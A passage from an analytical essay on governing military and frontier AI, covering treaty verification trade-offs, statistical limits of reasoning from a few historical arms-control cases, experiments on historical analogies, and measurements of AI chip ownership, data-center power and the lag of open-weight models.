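He also proposes an AI version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory to observe their armed forces. Governments would run agreed tests on one another's models. The tests could show what a model can do without revealing how its developers built it. But a government could hand over a weaker model and hide its best one, and Hickey acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running. The tests would probably be more useful for building trust between allies than for catching a government determined to cheat.

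### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring tools could worsen this trade-off for AI. His proposed US-Chinese agreement on declaring large training runs would rely on records from the chips, and those records reveal more as analysis improves. A series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. Rivals can also store the data and study it later with more capable AI.

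Fear of espionage leads the inspected state to share less. The other side then has more doubt about compliance, which its domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which renews the fear of espionage. Each improvement in monitoring can therefore make an agreement less likely.

Daley finds many of the same pressures behind the disagreement in the 1963 test-ban talks over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union had objected for years that compulsory inspections would become espionage, as Coe and Vaynman document. American opponents of a ban pointed out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible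 but hard to do in secret, and opponents tended to assume the conditions most favorable to a cheat.

The loop isn't inevitable, though. The negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty escaped a similar one when the Americans asked for less access and the Soviet leadership decided it could safely allow more. Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that demands for proof need not keep growing, because deterring cheating doesn't require catching every violation. Better tools help only if they improve the detection of banned training runs faster than they improve spying. Daley doesn't measure either, so he identifies a danger without showing how likely it is.

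His remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. The factory sensor of the 1980s did something like this for missiles. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but they haven't shown that the method would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

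Governments could also let a neutral body inspect both sides and report only whether each had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to trust the body to resist infiltration, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq is a bad precedent.

Any such system would also have to be ready quickly. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter development cycles, because the size of a training run is only a temporary guide to what a model can do. Reasoning models can become more capable by using more computing power when they run, with no new training run to declare.

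## What a handful of historical cases can prove

Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone contains five episodes, and states reached an agreement in one of them. Vermeer's comparison covers four technologies. More research wouldn't make these samples much larger, because states have fought with only a few dozen distinct technologies since the Industrial Revolution.

### Why four cases fit thousands of rules

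Vermeer scored technologies on four traits: risk, dual use, barriers to entry and controllable assets. If each trait is scored yes or no, there are 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, possible profiles. A complete rule for predicting governability classifies every profile as governable or not, so there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible rules.

Four technologies with different profiles determine four of the 16 verdicts. The other 12 could each be yes or no, so 4,096 (2<sup>12</sup>) rules fit all four cases. If AI's profile differs from all four, AI is governable under exactly half of these rules. Even 15 historical cases, one for every profile except AI's, would leave two rules that differ only in their verdict on AI.

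Most of these rules are silly. Under some of them, a technology is governable *because* nobody can control its assets. A reasonable restriction is that gaining a favorable trait never makes a technology harder to govern. This means leaving out dual use, which could be favorable or unfavorable. Suppose also, as in the earlier scoring example, that nuclear technology and genetic engineering count as governed, that the internet and encryption don't, and that the internet's barriers count as high.

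If the internet's barriers count as high, exactly two rules fit the cases. One requires risk and controllable assets, and under it nobody can govern AI's weights. The other accepts high barriers as a substitute for controllable assets, and under it governments can govern the weights. If the internet's barriers count as low, five rules fit, and AI's weights are governable under three of them. The cases don't show which rule is right, so an analyst needs some other reason to think that high barriers do or don't help governments.

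All these rules also depend on the same traits always producing the same result. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson attacked this assumption in 1991 with an example from traffic accidents. A drunk driver may get home safely and a sober one may crash, so someone who studied only a few trips could conclude that drunk driving is harmless. A small sample of technologies can mislead in the same way. If a true rule predicts each outcome correctly 80% of the time, the chance that four independent cases all follow it is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. An analyst who insisted on a perfect fit would reject the true rule more often than not.

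### What one agreement in five says about the odds

An analyst can instead estimate how often agreements succeed. Bayesian statistics starts with a view of which success rates are plausible, called a prior, and updates it with the cases. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the average estimate is then

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

One agreement in five episodes gives an estimated success rate of 2/7, or 29%, under Laplace's rule of succession. The true rate has a 95% probability of lying between about 4% and 64%, so the five episodes are compatible both with near-certain failure and with success more than half the time.

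The one agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale. If it counts as a failure, the average falls to 1/7, or 14%.

A person's verdict depends as much on their prior as on the treaty. Suppose a pessimist starts as if she had already seen one success in ten similar cases, and an optimist as if he had seen seven.

| Prior | Estimate after one agreement in five | Estimate after none in five |
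|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 29% (4% to 64%) | 14% (0.4% to 46%) |
| Pessimist | 13% (2% to 34%) | 7% (0.2% to 23%) |
| Optimist | 53% (29% to 77%) | 47% (23% to 71%) |

The optimist could defend his prior by noting that states agreed on some limit in 21 of the 24 episodes outside the dead zone. The pessimist would reply that those technologies fall outside it because they were easier to control. They are then back to the old argument over which technologies AI resembles. If there were 100 episodes and 20 had ended in agreement, their estimates would be close, at 19% and 25%. With only five episodes, they remain about as far apart as most people in this debate.

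The theory behind the dead zone also implies that, among technologies that are equally hard to distinguish, states more often succeed in limiting those with narrower uses. States limited three of the six technologies in this narrower group. With uniform priors for both groups, the probability that narrower use goes with a higher success rate is 82%. Counting the biological treaty as a failure raises it to 95%, a level many researchers treat as strong evidence.

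That jump depends on judging one treaty more strictly than the others. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that cheating doesn't always mean an agreement has failed. The Soviet Union, for instance, broke the 1972 treaty on missile defenses by building a forbidden radar, but the treaty survived and the superpowers later negotiated new ones. Syria's use of chemical weapons didn't lead many other countries to use them. If secret cheating makes a treaty a failure, the nuclear and chemical treaties are failures too. That leaves one success in six against none in five, and the probability of a real difference drops to 73%.

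### Choosing cases by how they turned out

Researchers often study the cases that made a subject famous, and this can mislead them. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) illustrates the problem with a theory of economic growth. Many scholars had concluded that repressing labor helps growth because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments kept labor unions weak.

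Geddes scored developing countries on labor repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often, but nobody had been studying them. The East Asian sample was misleading, even though researchers had picked it by region, because average growth in East Asia was unusually high. Geddes doesn't claim to have disproved the theory that labor repression helps growth, since other influences on growth could be hiding a real effect.

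People debating AI governance tend to choose cases by their outcomes, citing nuclear weapons because control largely worked and encryption because it didn't. Vermeer chose technologies whose governance influential people wanted to copy, which tends to leave out obscure failures because people seldom propose copying them. All 43 works that Hatz reviews draw on the nuclear domain, so counting them is a poor measure of how much independent evidence they contain.

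### Counting the treaties that nobody wanted

Researchers who include failures in a study have to decide which non-events count as failures. No treaty limits electricity, but it would be odd to call this a failure of arms control. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise including a negative case only if the outcome was possible.

Vaynman and Volpe followed a similar principle when they left components and other supporting technologies out of their study. Their appendix rates twelve of these technologies, and ten would fall in the dead zone, including the telegraph, railroads and electricity. None of the ten has an arms control agreement, so counting them as failures would make the record one agreement in 15 cases and cut the average estimate from 29% to 12%.

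Deciding where an agreement was possible takes judgment, and the answer can change. A researcher in 1990 could reasonably have left out semiconductors, one of the ten cases, but governments now argue about limiting AI chips, so future failures to agree on limits should count.

Cases can also influence one another. Governments learn from earlier treaties, and the same few powers negotiate most of them. Egel and Vaynman note that American-Soviet agreements began to include a joint commission for settling complaints in 1972, and later ones kept the idea. The biologists who called for a moratorium on editing embryos knew about the pause of the 1970s. Such cases tell an analyst less than the same number of unrelated ones. If the average correlation between cases is *r*, then *n* of them are worth about

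*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 29 episodes would be worth fewer than eight. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but zero is an implausible guess.

### The technologies that people held back

People built all four of Vermeer's technologies and all 24 in the dead-zone study. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people also commonly slow technologies down out of caution. In her view, the world "barely pursues any technologies", whereas people who think AI is unstoppable often assume that someone will develop any technology that is valuable enough.

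Grace lists valuable technologies that seem to have advanced much more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and many kinds of medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also doubts that economic incentives are as strong as people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mold could kill bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939.

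*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, gives rough values for three cases the group has investigated. It estimates that the lack of vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. If that is even roughly right, people can hold back a technology despite its enormous value, and doing so can be a terrible mistake.

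Adding these quiet cases raises the estimated success rate considerably. If two of Vermeer's four technologies count as governed, a uniform prior gives an expected success rate of 50%. Adding the three investigated cases as successes raises it to 67%, and also adding the eleven that AI Impacts lists as plausible but hasn't investigated raises it to 85%.

The 85% figure is not a believable success rate, though, because a technology gets onto the list only if people held it back. This is another sample chosen by outcome. Adding technologies that spread despite attempts to stop them, such as crossbows and PGP, could lower the figure again. Grace's cases are good evidence against the claim that people always develop valuable technologies, but they can't show how often restraint works.

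The reasons for restraint are often unclear as well. Grace calls her list a set of guesses and acknowledges that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons may not be very useful. Legal scholar Matthijs Maas includes electric cars in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He attributes their decline after the 1900s to drivers who saw gasoline cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The poor batteries of the time seem at least as good an explanation. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more investigation.

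Maas also suggests the list may be too short, because abandoned projects leave fewer records and people later assume that an unbuilt technology could never have worked. One of his better examples, nuclear weapons programs, avoids much of the selection problem because it includes both states that built a bomb and states that didn't. Of the roughly 31 to 38 programs that states started or considered, most ended without a bomb. That gives a rate for a defined group, although states gave up for many reasons and some had barely begun.

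Even a high rate of past restraint might not carry over to AI. Maas points out that restraint came more easily when a project had a long and uncertain path to success, no profitable products along the way, and a single institution in charge. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes the same contrast with nuclear power, arguing that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and may recover its costs a few years later.

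### How much one case can contain

One defense of small samples is that a single case can contain several pieces of evidence. Mahoney (2012) describes how researchers use process tracing to test whether a particular event caused a particular outcome in one case. They search letters, minutes and interviews for evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another. The strength of each piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

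One claim is that states resist inspections because inspectors would see too much, rather than because they want to cheat. In the 1980s American officials backed away from their own proposal for inspections almost anywhere after realizing that Soviet inspectors would enter sensitive factories. If this retreat is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, an analyst who began with even odds should now be 80% confident in the claim. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programs also fits the claim. If that is also four times as likely, the two cases together are 16 times as likely, and confidence rises to 94%.

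The ratios are invented, and researchers can multiply them only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two officials who repeat the same story count as one piece of evidence. Someone who looks for documents that fit a theory will also find some, so each one is weaker evidence. Still, this method is a much better way to learn about a mechanism than counting treaties, though it doesn't show how often the mechanism decides the outcome or whether it applies to AI.

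### When choosing only successes is the right method

Geddes's warning has an exception. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, argues that choosing cases by outcome is the correct way to test a necessary condition. To find out whether revolutions require a crisis of the state, a researcher should collect revolutions and check whether a crisis came before each one, because a crisis without a revolution doesn't count against the claim.

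He applies this to a table in which Geddes tested Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions on Latin America. In five cases a country lost a war or territory and had no revolution within 20 years. These cases count heavily against the idea that defeat is enough to cause revolution but are irrelevant to whether it is necessary. The cases that matter for that are Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, which had revolutions without a recent defeat.

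Dion also shows that a few successes can be enough. Suppose an analyst gives even odds to two hypotheses, that the condition is necessary or that successes have it only half the time by chance. After *n* successes that all had the condition, the probability that it is necessary is

1 / (1 + 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>)

One success raises it from 50% to 67%, four raise it to 94% and five to 97%.

The result depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. If successes would have the condition 90% of the time anyway, the analyst needs 28 successes in a row with the condition to pass 95%. Dion accepts that common conditions require large samples. A definition of "crisis" broad enough to cover Mexico and Nicaragua would make crises more common, so each success would be weaker evidence.

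In the scoring example, both governed technologies had controllable assets, but so did three of the four technologies overall. A reasonable rival hypothesis is therefore that controllable assets are not necessary, and that a governed technology has a 75% chance of having them anyway. Against that rival, two successes make it only 64% likely that controllable assets are necessary. Reaching 95% would take eleven governed technologies, all with controllable assets.

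A single exception refutes the claim that a condition is strictly necessary for success, but it does less damage to the looser claim that the condition is usually present. Suppose the looser claim is that the condition accompanies 95% of successes, a rival claim puts the figure at 50%, and the two start out equally likely. After four successes with the condition and one without, the looser claim is 57% likely. Dion thinks researchers should usually start with the strict version anyway, because an exception then forces them to explain what happened instead of dismissing it as chance.

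### What an analyst can responsibly claim

Small samples are most useful for refuting sweeping claims. One lasting agreement between enemies shows that rivalry doesn't make control impossible, and the secret Soviet weapons program shows that signing a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance. Both conclusions can safely be applied to AI because neither depends on how often such things happen.

A forecast also has to assume that military AI belongs in the dead zone and resembles the five episodes there. With those assumptions and a uniform prior, the chance of an agreement is about 29%. Vaynman and Volpe's prediction of "insurmountable challenges" is much stronger than this. To defend it, they must rely on their account of why inspections fail and argue that AI is a worse case than most of the five.

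An analyst should publish such a figure with its interval, along with the result when the disputed treaties are counted the other way. She should also say in advance what would change her mind. Two new agreements in the dead zone would raise the estimate from 29% to 44%, and two new failures would lower it to 22%. A verdict that two events can change this much is a poor basis for any policy that would be disastrous if the verdict were wrong.

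## Experiments on how people draw lessons from history

Optimists and pessimists start from different expectations, and a handful of treaties is too little evidence to bring them to agreement. Those expectations may rest on good reasons, or on whichever comparison came to mind first. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how easily an analogy changes people's judgment and whether people weigh evidence fairly once they have taken a side.

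### The same crisis with different echoes

In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They rated a player higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

He then asked 42 political science undergraduates how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which a dictatorship threatened a small democracy. Some students read a version with incidental details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars. Others read one with details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention.

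Gilovich's sample is very small. At the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter asking a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly needs about 3.92/*d*<sup>2</sup> people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d*. Two groups of 21 could therefore reliably reveal only gaps of about 43 percentage points or more. Although this calculation only roughly fits Gilovich's design, it suggests that his experiment could show that the effect exists but not how large it is.

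*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024) gives a much better estimate of how much historical analogies persuade people. In three preregistered experiments, 4,444 Americans read about a president's response to a foreign crisis, and the researchers varied whether the president justified it with a historical analogy. The analogy raised agreement that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It worked better than an appeal to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. Much of its effect may therefore come from offering any sensible reason.

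Most earlier studies had found weak effects or none. In Chile, comparing police brutality with repression under the Pinochet dictatorship raised support for police reform only among people already inclined to favor it. A single analogy therefore seems unlikely to turn a pessimist about AI into an optimist. But people who work on AI policy hear the same few analogies for years, and none of these experiments tests the effect of that repetition.

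### Korea and the decisions of 1965

Researchers cannot randomly assign a president's advisers to a historical comparison, so in *Analogies at War* (1992) the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used archives and interviews to reconstruct how Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided to send American forces into Vietnam. Many of them compared Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had turned back a communist invasion in 1950 but had also drawn China into the war. Khong argues that this comparison made intervention seem more sensible and the heaviest bombing of North Vietnam less so, because the bombing might bring China in again.

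George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought the better comparison was France's war in Vietnam, which France had lost in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with a memo on why the French case was different. Ball had also listed the ways Vietnam differed from Korea, without changing his colleagues' minds.

Officials may choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards. Khong's best reply is that they used the same analogies in private, and that the Korea analogy explains the form of intervention they chose. But officials also had to persuade one another in private, so the archives make it likely that the analogy influenced them but don't prove it. Blair and colleagues describe similar conclusions by Ernest May and Robert Jervis, who found that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that occurs to them without considering others.

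### Histories that never happened

Experts know more history than students, but they can use that knowledge to defend what they already believe. Philip Tetlock tested this in *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), a series of twelve studies. He asked experts about "what if" claims, such as whether Soviet communism would have become less brutal if the party had removed Stalin in the 1920s. Their answers tended to follow their political outlook. He also asked experts to imagine that historians had found archival documents bearing on such a claim. The experts judged the research more harshly when the documents contradicted their view.

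Tetlock also questioned experts whose forecasts had failed. Many kept their confidence by arguing that they had almost been right, that the event would still happen or that some unforeseeable shock had intervened.

These defenses are hard to rule out because each is sometimes correct. Both sides of the AI debate can use them. An optimist can blame the failure of a chip control on poor enforcement, and a pessimist whose predicted collapse hasn't arrived can say it needs another year. Crediting the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the small number of nuclear powers is itself a "what if" claim about a world without the treaty.

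### Whether mixed evidence drives people apart

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper tested how people who disagree respond to the same mixed evidence. From a survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates, they chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. The students rated both studies, and the change in their own views, on scales from −8 to 8.

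| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |

By their own account, the two groups ended up further apart. But when the students had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving toward it. They diverged after reading about the methods and the criticisms, which gave them material for arguments. Historical cases supply far more such detail than a short summary of a study.

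The experiment had two serious weaknesses. The students judged their own change, and all of them saw both studies, so there was no comparison group. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in self-reported views on capital punishment, but replications that compared people's attitudes before and after seeing the evidence did not. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded that mixed evidence does make moderate people more extreme, but infrequently.

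*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports the most informative test, three large survey experiments that randomly assigned people to different information. One included a repeat of the 1979 procedure with 50 supporters and 68 opponents. Both groups again rated the study that favored their side as better, and again reported moving apart, by 2.6 points in one direction and 3.1 in the other. But when the researchers compared people who had received different evidence, both supporters and opponents had moved toward the evidence. People who report how much their views have changed may partly be restating which side they are on. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the published article, none of which changes this finding.

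Hostile arguments can still polarize people. *Confronting Core Issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions. Participants became more entrenched only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

The uneven rating of evidence has held up much better than the polarization. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, looked harder for flaws in them and judged them weaker.

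### When it is reasonable to distrust a study

Uneven ratings can be rational. Suppose an optimist is 90% sure that chip controls slow a rival's AI development, and a pessimist is 10% sure. Both think any study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gets the right answer, and a worthless one is equally likely to be right or wrong. A new study then finds the controls had no effect. That result has a 25% chance if the controls work and a 75% chance if they don't.

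| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the controls before the study | 90% | 10% |
| Confidence after the study | 75% | 4% |
| Chance that the study is sound | 17% | 64% |

The two readers disagree sharply about the study's quality, and neither has made a mistake. Both lose confidence in the controls, much as the participants in Guess and Coppock's experiments changed their views in the same direction. An equally credible study with the opposite result would return both to their original views. Two fair-minded people can therefore read the same literature and still disagree widely.

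The optimist would be wrong to ignore the study entirely because of its low rating, though her conclusion might still be true. Someone can become an optimist because of an irrelevant resemblance to the nuclear age, and chips may still turn out to be easy to control. Pessimists are open to the same distortions, so general evidence of bias favors neither side.

### Experiments on comparisons for AI

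In *AI is Like…*, Maas reviewed why analogies matter for AI policy. But no one appears to have published an experiment that gives people different *historical* analogies for AI and measures their support for regulating it.

The nearest attempt is FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Between July 2022 and March 2023, this communications research group ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults and measured their support for policies to prevent AI from causing harm. One message compared AI to an amplifier that boosts society's biases. The control group read nothing, so any difference could come from the metaphor or from learning that AI can be biased. All the messages were also about bias, a very different problem from controlling a dangerous technology.

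Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested wording more carefully in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems, some using humanlike terms such as "think" and others using plainer terms. The wording had little or no immediate effect on people's views. Another 97 people's views changed substantially after they read articles about AI's dangers, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The articles also covered many other dangers, so the nuclear comparison may have contributed nothing. The researchers asked about matters such as loss of human control, but not about support for regulation.

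Other messages have changed people's policy preferences. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025) found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. In an earlier experiment, in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages about competition with China changed little. The exception was a message about the risks of an arms race, which led to a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Information about AI's benefits and dangers seems to affect people more than the vocabulary does.

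The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have three groups each read an argument comparing AI with a different technology: nuclear weapons, encryption or ordinary consumer products. The third comparison is included because the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law, as Hatz notes. A fourth group would read an equally long argument with no history in it. Detecting an effect of 7.4 points would take about 720 people in each group, or 2,900 in all.

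The questions would have to be specific, because one analogy can support opposite policies. Gibbons points out that people cite nuclear history when proposing an international agency to prevent AI dangers, but that a US congressional commission also cited it in 2024 when recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race toward advanced AI. An analogy that made people more worried about AI might therefore raise support for both a treaty and a race.

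### Ways to draw better lessons

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment and asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. These students' ratings stayed about as lopsided as before. Other students were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite, and this largely removed the bias. An optimist who dismisses a report of widespread chip smuggling could ask whether she would have accepted the same methods if the report had found none.

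Another popular remedy is to ask people to explain how a policy works. A 2013 study found that people took more moderate positions after trying to do so, but *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, in which none of the key effects was statistically significant.

Using several analogies has better support. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Other experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was and recorded how it had ended. Forecasts the researchers derived from these lists were right 46% of the time. The figure was 60% for experts who could think of at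 least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though they probably knew more to begin with.

The best evidence for committing in advance comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After researchers had to register that outcome before starting, only 2 of 25 trials reported one. Researchers could no longer pick the measure that looked best after seeing the results, though other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

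A forecaster of AI governance can do the same by writing down a measure, a threshold and a date. A pessimist might commit to raising her estimate if the United States and China exchange declarations of large training runs by the end of 2028 and neither accuses the other of hiding one in the following two years. She should also say how far she would raise it, because a promise only to reconsider would let her claim that she had almost been right.

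## Measurements of how concentrated and how copyable AI is

Forecasters who commit to a measure in advance need one that somebody tracks. Researchers now estimate who owns AI chips, how much power the largest data centers can draw, and how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, whose weights companies keep private. Forecasters can test the optimistic reading against the figures on chips and data centers, and the pessimistic one against the lag of open-weight models.

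### Who makes and owns the chips

Chip design seems somewhat less concentrated than in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-center AI chips above 90%. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a short bank note, puts it at over 80%, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of the market. Google, a major rival, develops its own chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. According to *AI chips*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. All three companies are American, so the US government still has authority over the main designers.

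Manufacturing is more concentrated, since it depends on TSMC and ASML. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, but progress looks slow so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. By then, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much high-speed memory and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, a gap of about a hundredfold. This forecast depends on US export controls holding.

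Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, or 5 million "H100-equivalents", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The companies that train frontier models often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 30% of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so a regulator can check their training runs with both the developer and the cloud company.

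Estimates of China's share of compute run from 5% to 15% because they count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. Customs and production data suggest that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 15% in China and 75% in the United States in a dataset of 500 large systems. These figures support the optimistic reading if the aim is to regulate American companies or keep chips from other countries, but much less if the aim is to restrain the United States itself.

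### What power draw reveals

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a data center's power capacity by multiplying the number of chips by the server power draw per chip, if the number of chips is known. Otherwise, it uses a less reliable method, estimating capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data center needs rows of this equipment.

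SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest AI data center in September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts by these methods. By November, Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so Colossus 2 probably has between 680 and 1,320 megawatts.

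Power is a rougher measure of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 megawatts of power capacity. The site has 18% of the power capacity of Colossus 2, an American site, but only 7% of its computing capacity, presumably because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. A treaty that capped megawatts would therefore allow an American site about two and a half times as much computing as a Chinese one.

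These estimates also come mostly from sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch finds candidates through company announcements, news reports and databases, then studies the images. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary smaller sites, because Epoch focuses on sites planned for about 100 megawatts or more and finds smaller ones harder to spot. The data show that outsiders can measure a known site fairly well, but not how often they would notice a secret one.

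A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order, could fit in one of these smaller sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 chips draw 25 megawatts, which implies about 36 megawatts for the site. Satellites are therefore much better suited to enforcing a rule on the very largest runs than a rule that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

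### How far behind the open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on an index and when the weights of an open-weight model with that score or lower became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. The usual figure of three months therefore depends partly on when the lag is measured. The lag at release also shows no clear trend, since Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

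Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

A lag in months can hide a growing difference in ability. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every *D* months, a lag of *L* months means they can handle tasks

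2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla puts *L* at 4.4 and *D* at 5.5, so the ratio is 1.74. If progress sped up until *D* was three months, the same lag would mean a ratio of 2.8.

### Why the lag is longer in cybersecurity

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a version of Epoch's index built only from cybersecurity tests. On this index, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

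The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they suggest open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks.

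The closed models also made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the leaders jump like this, followers fall further behind even if they keep improving at their usual pace.

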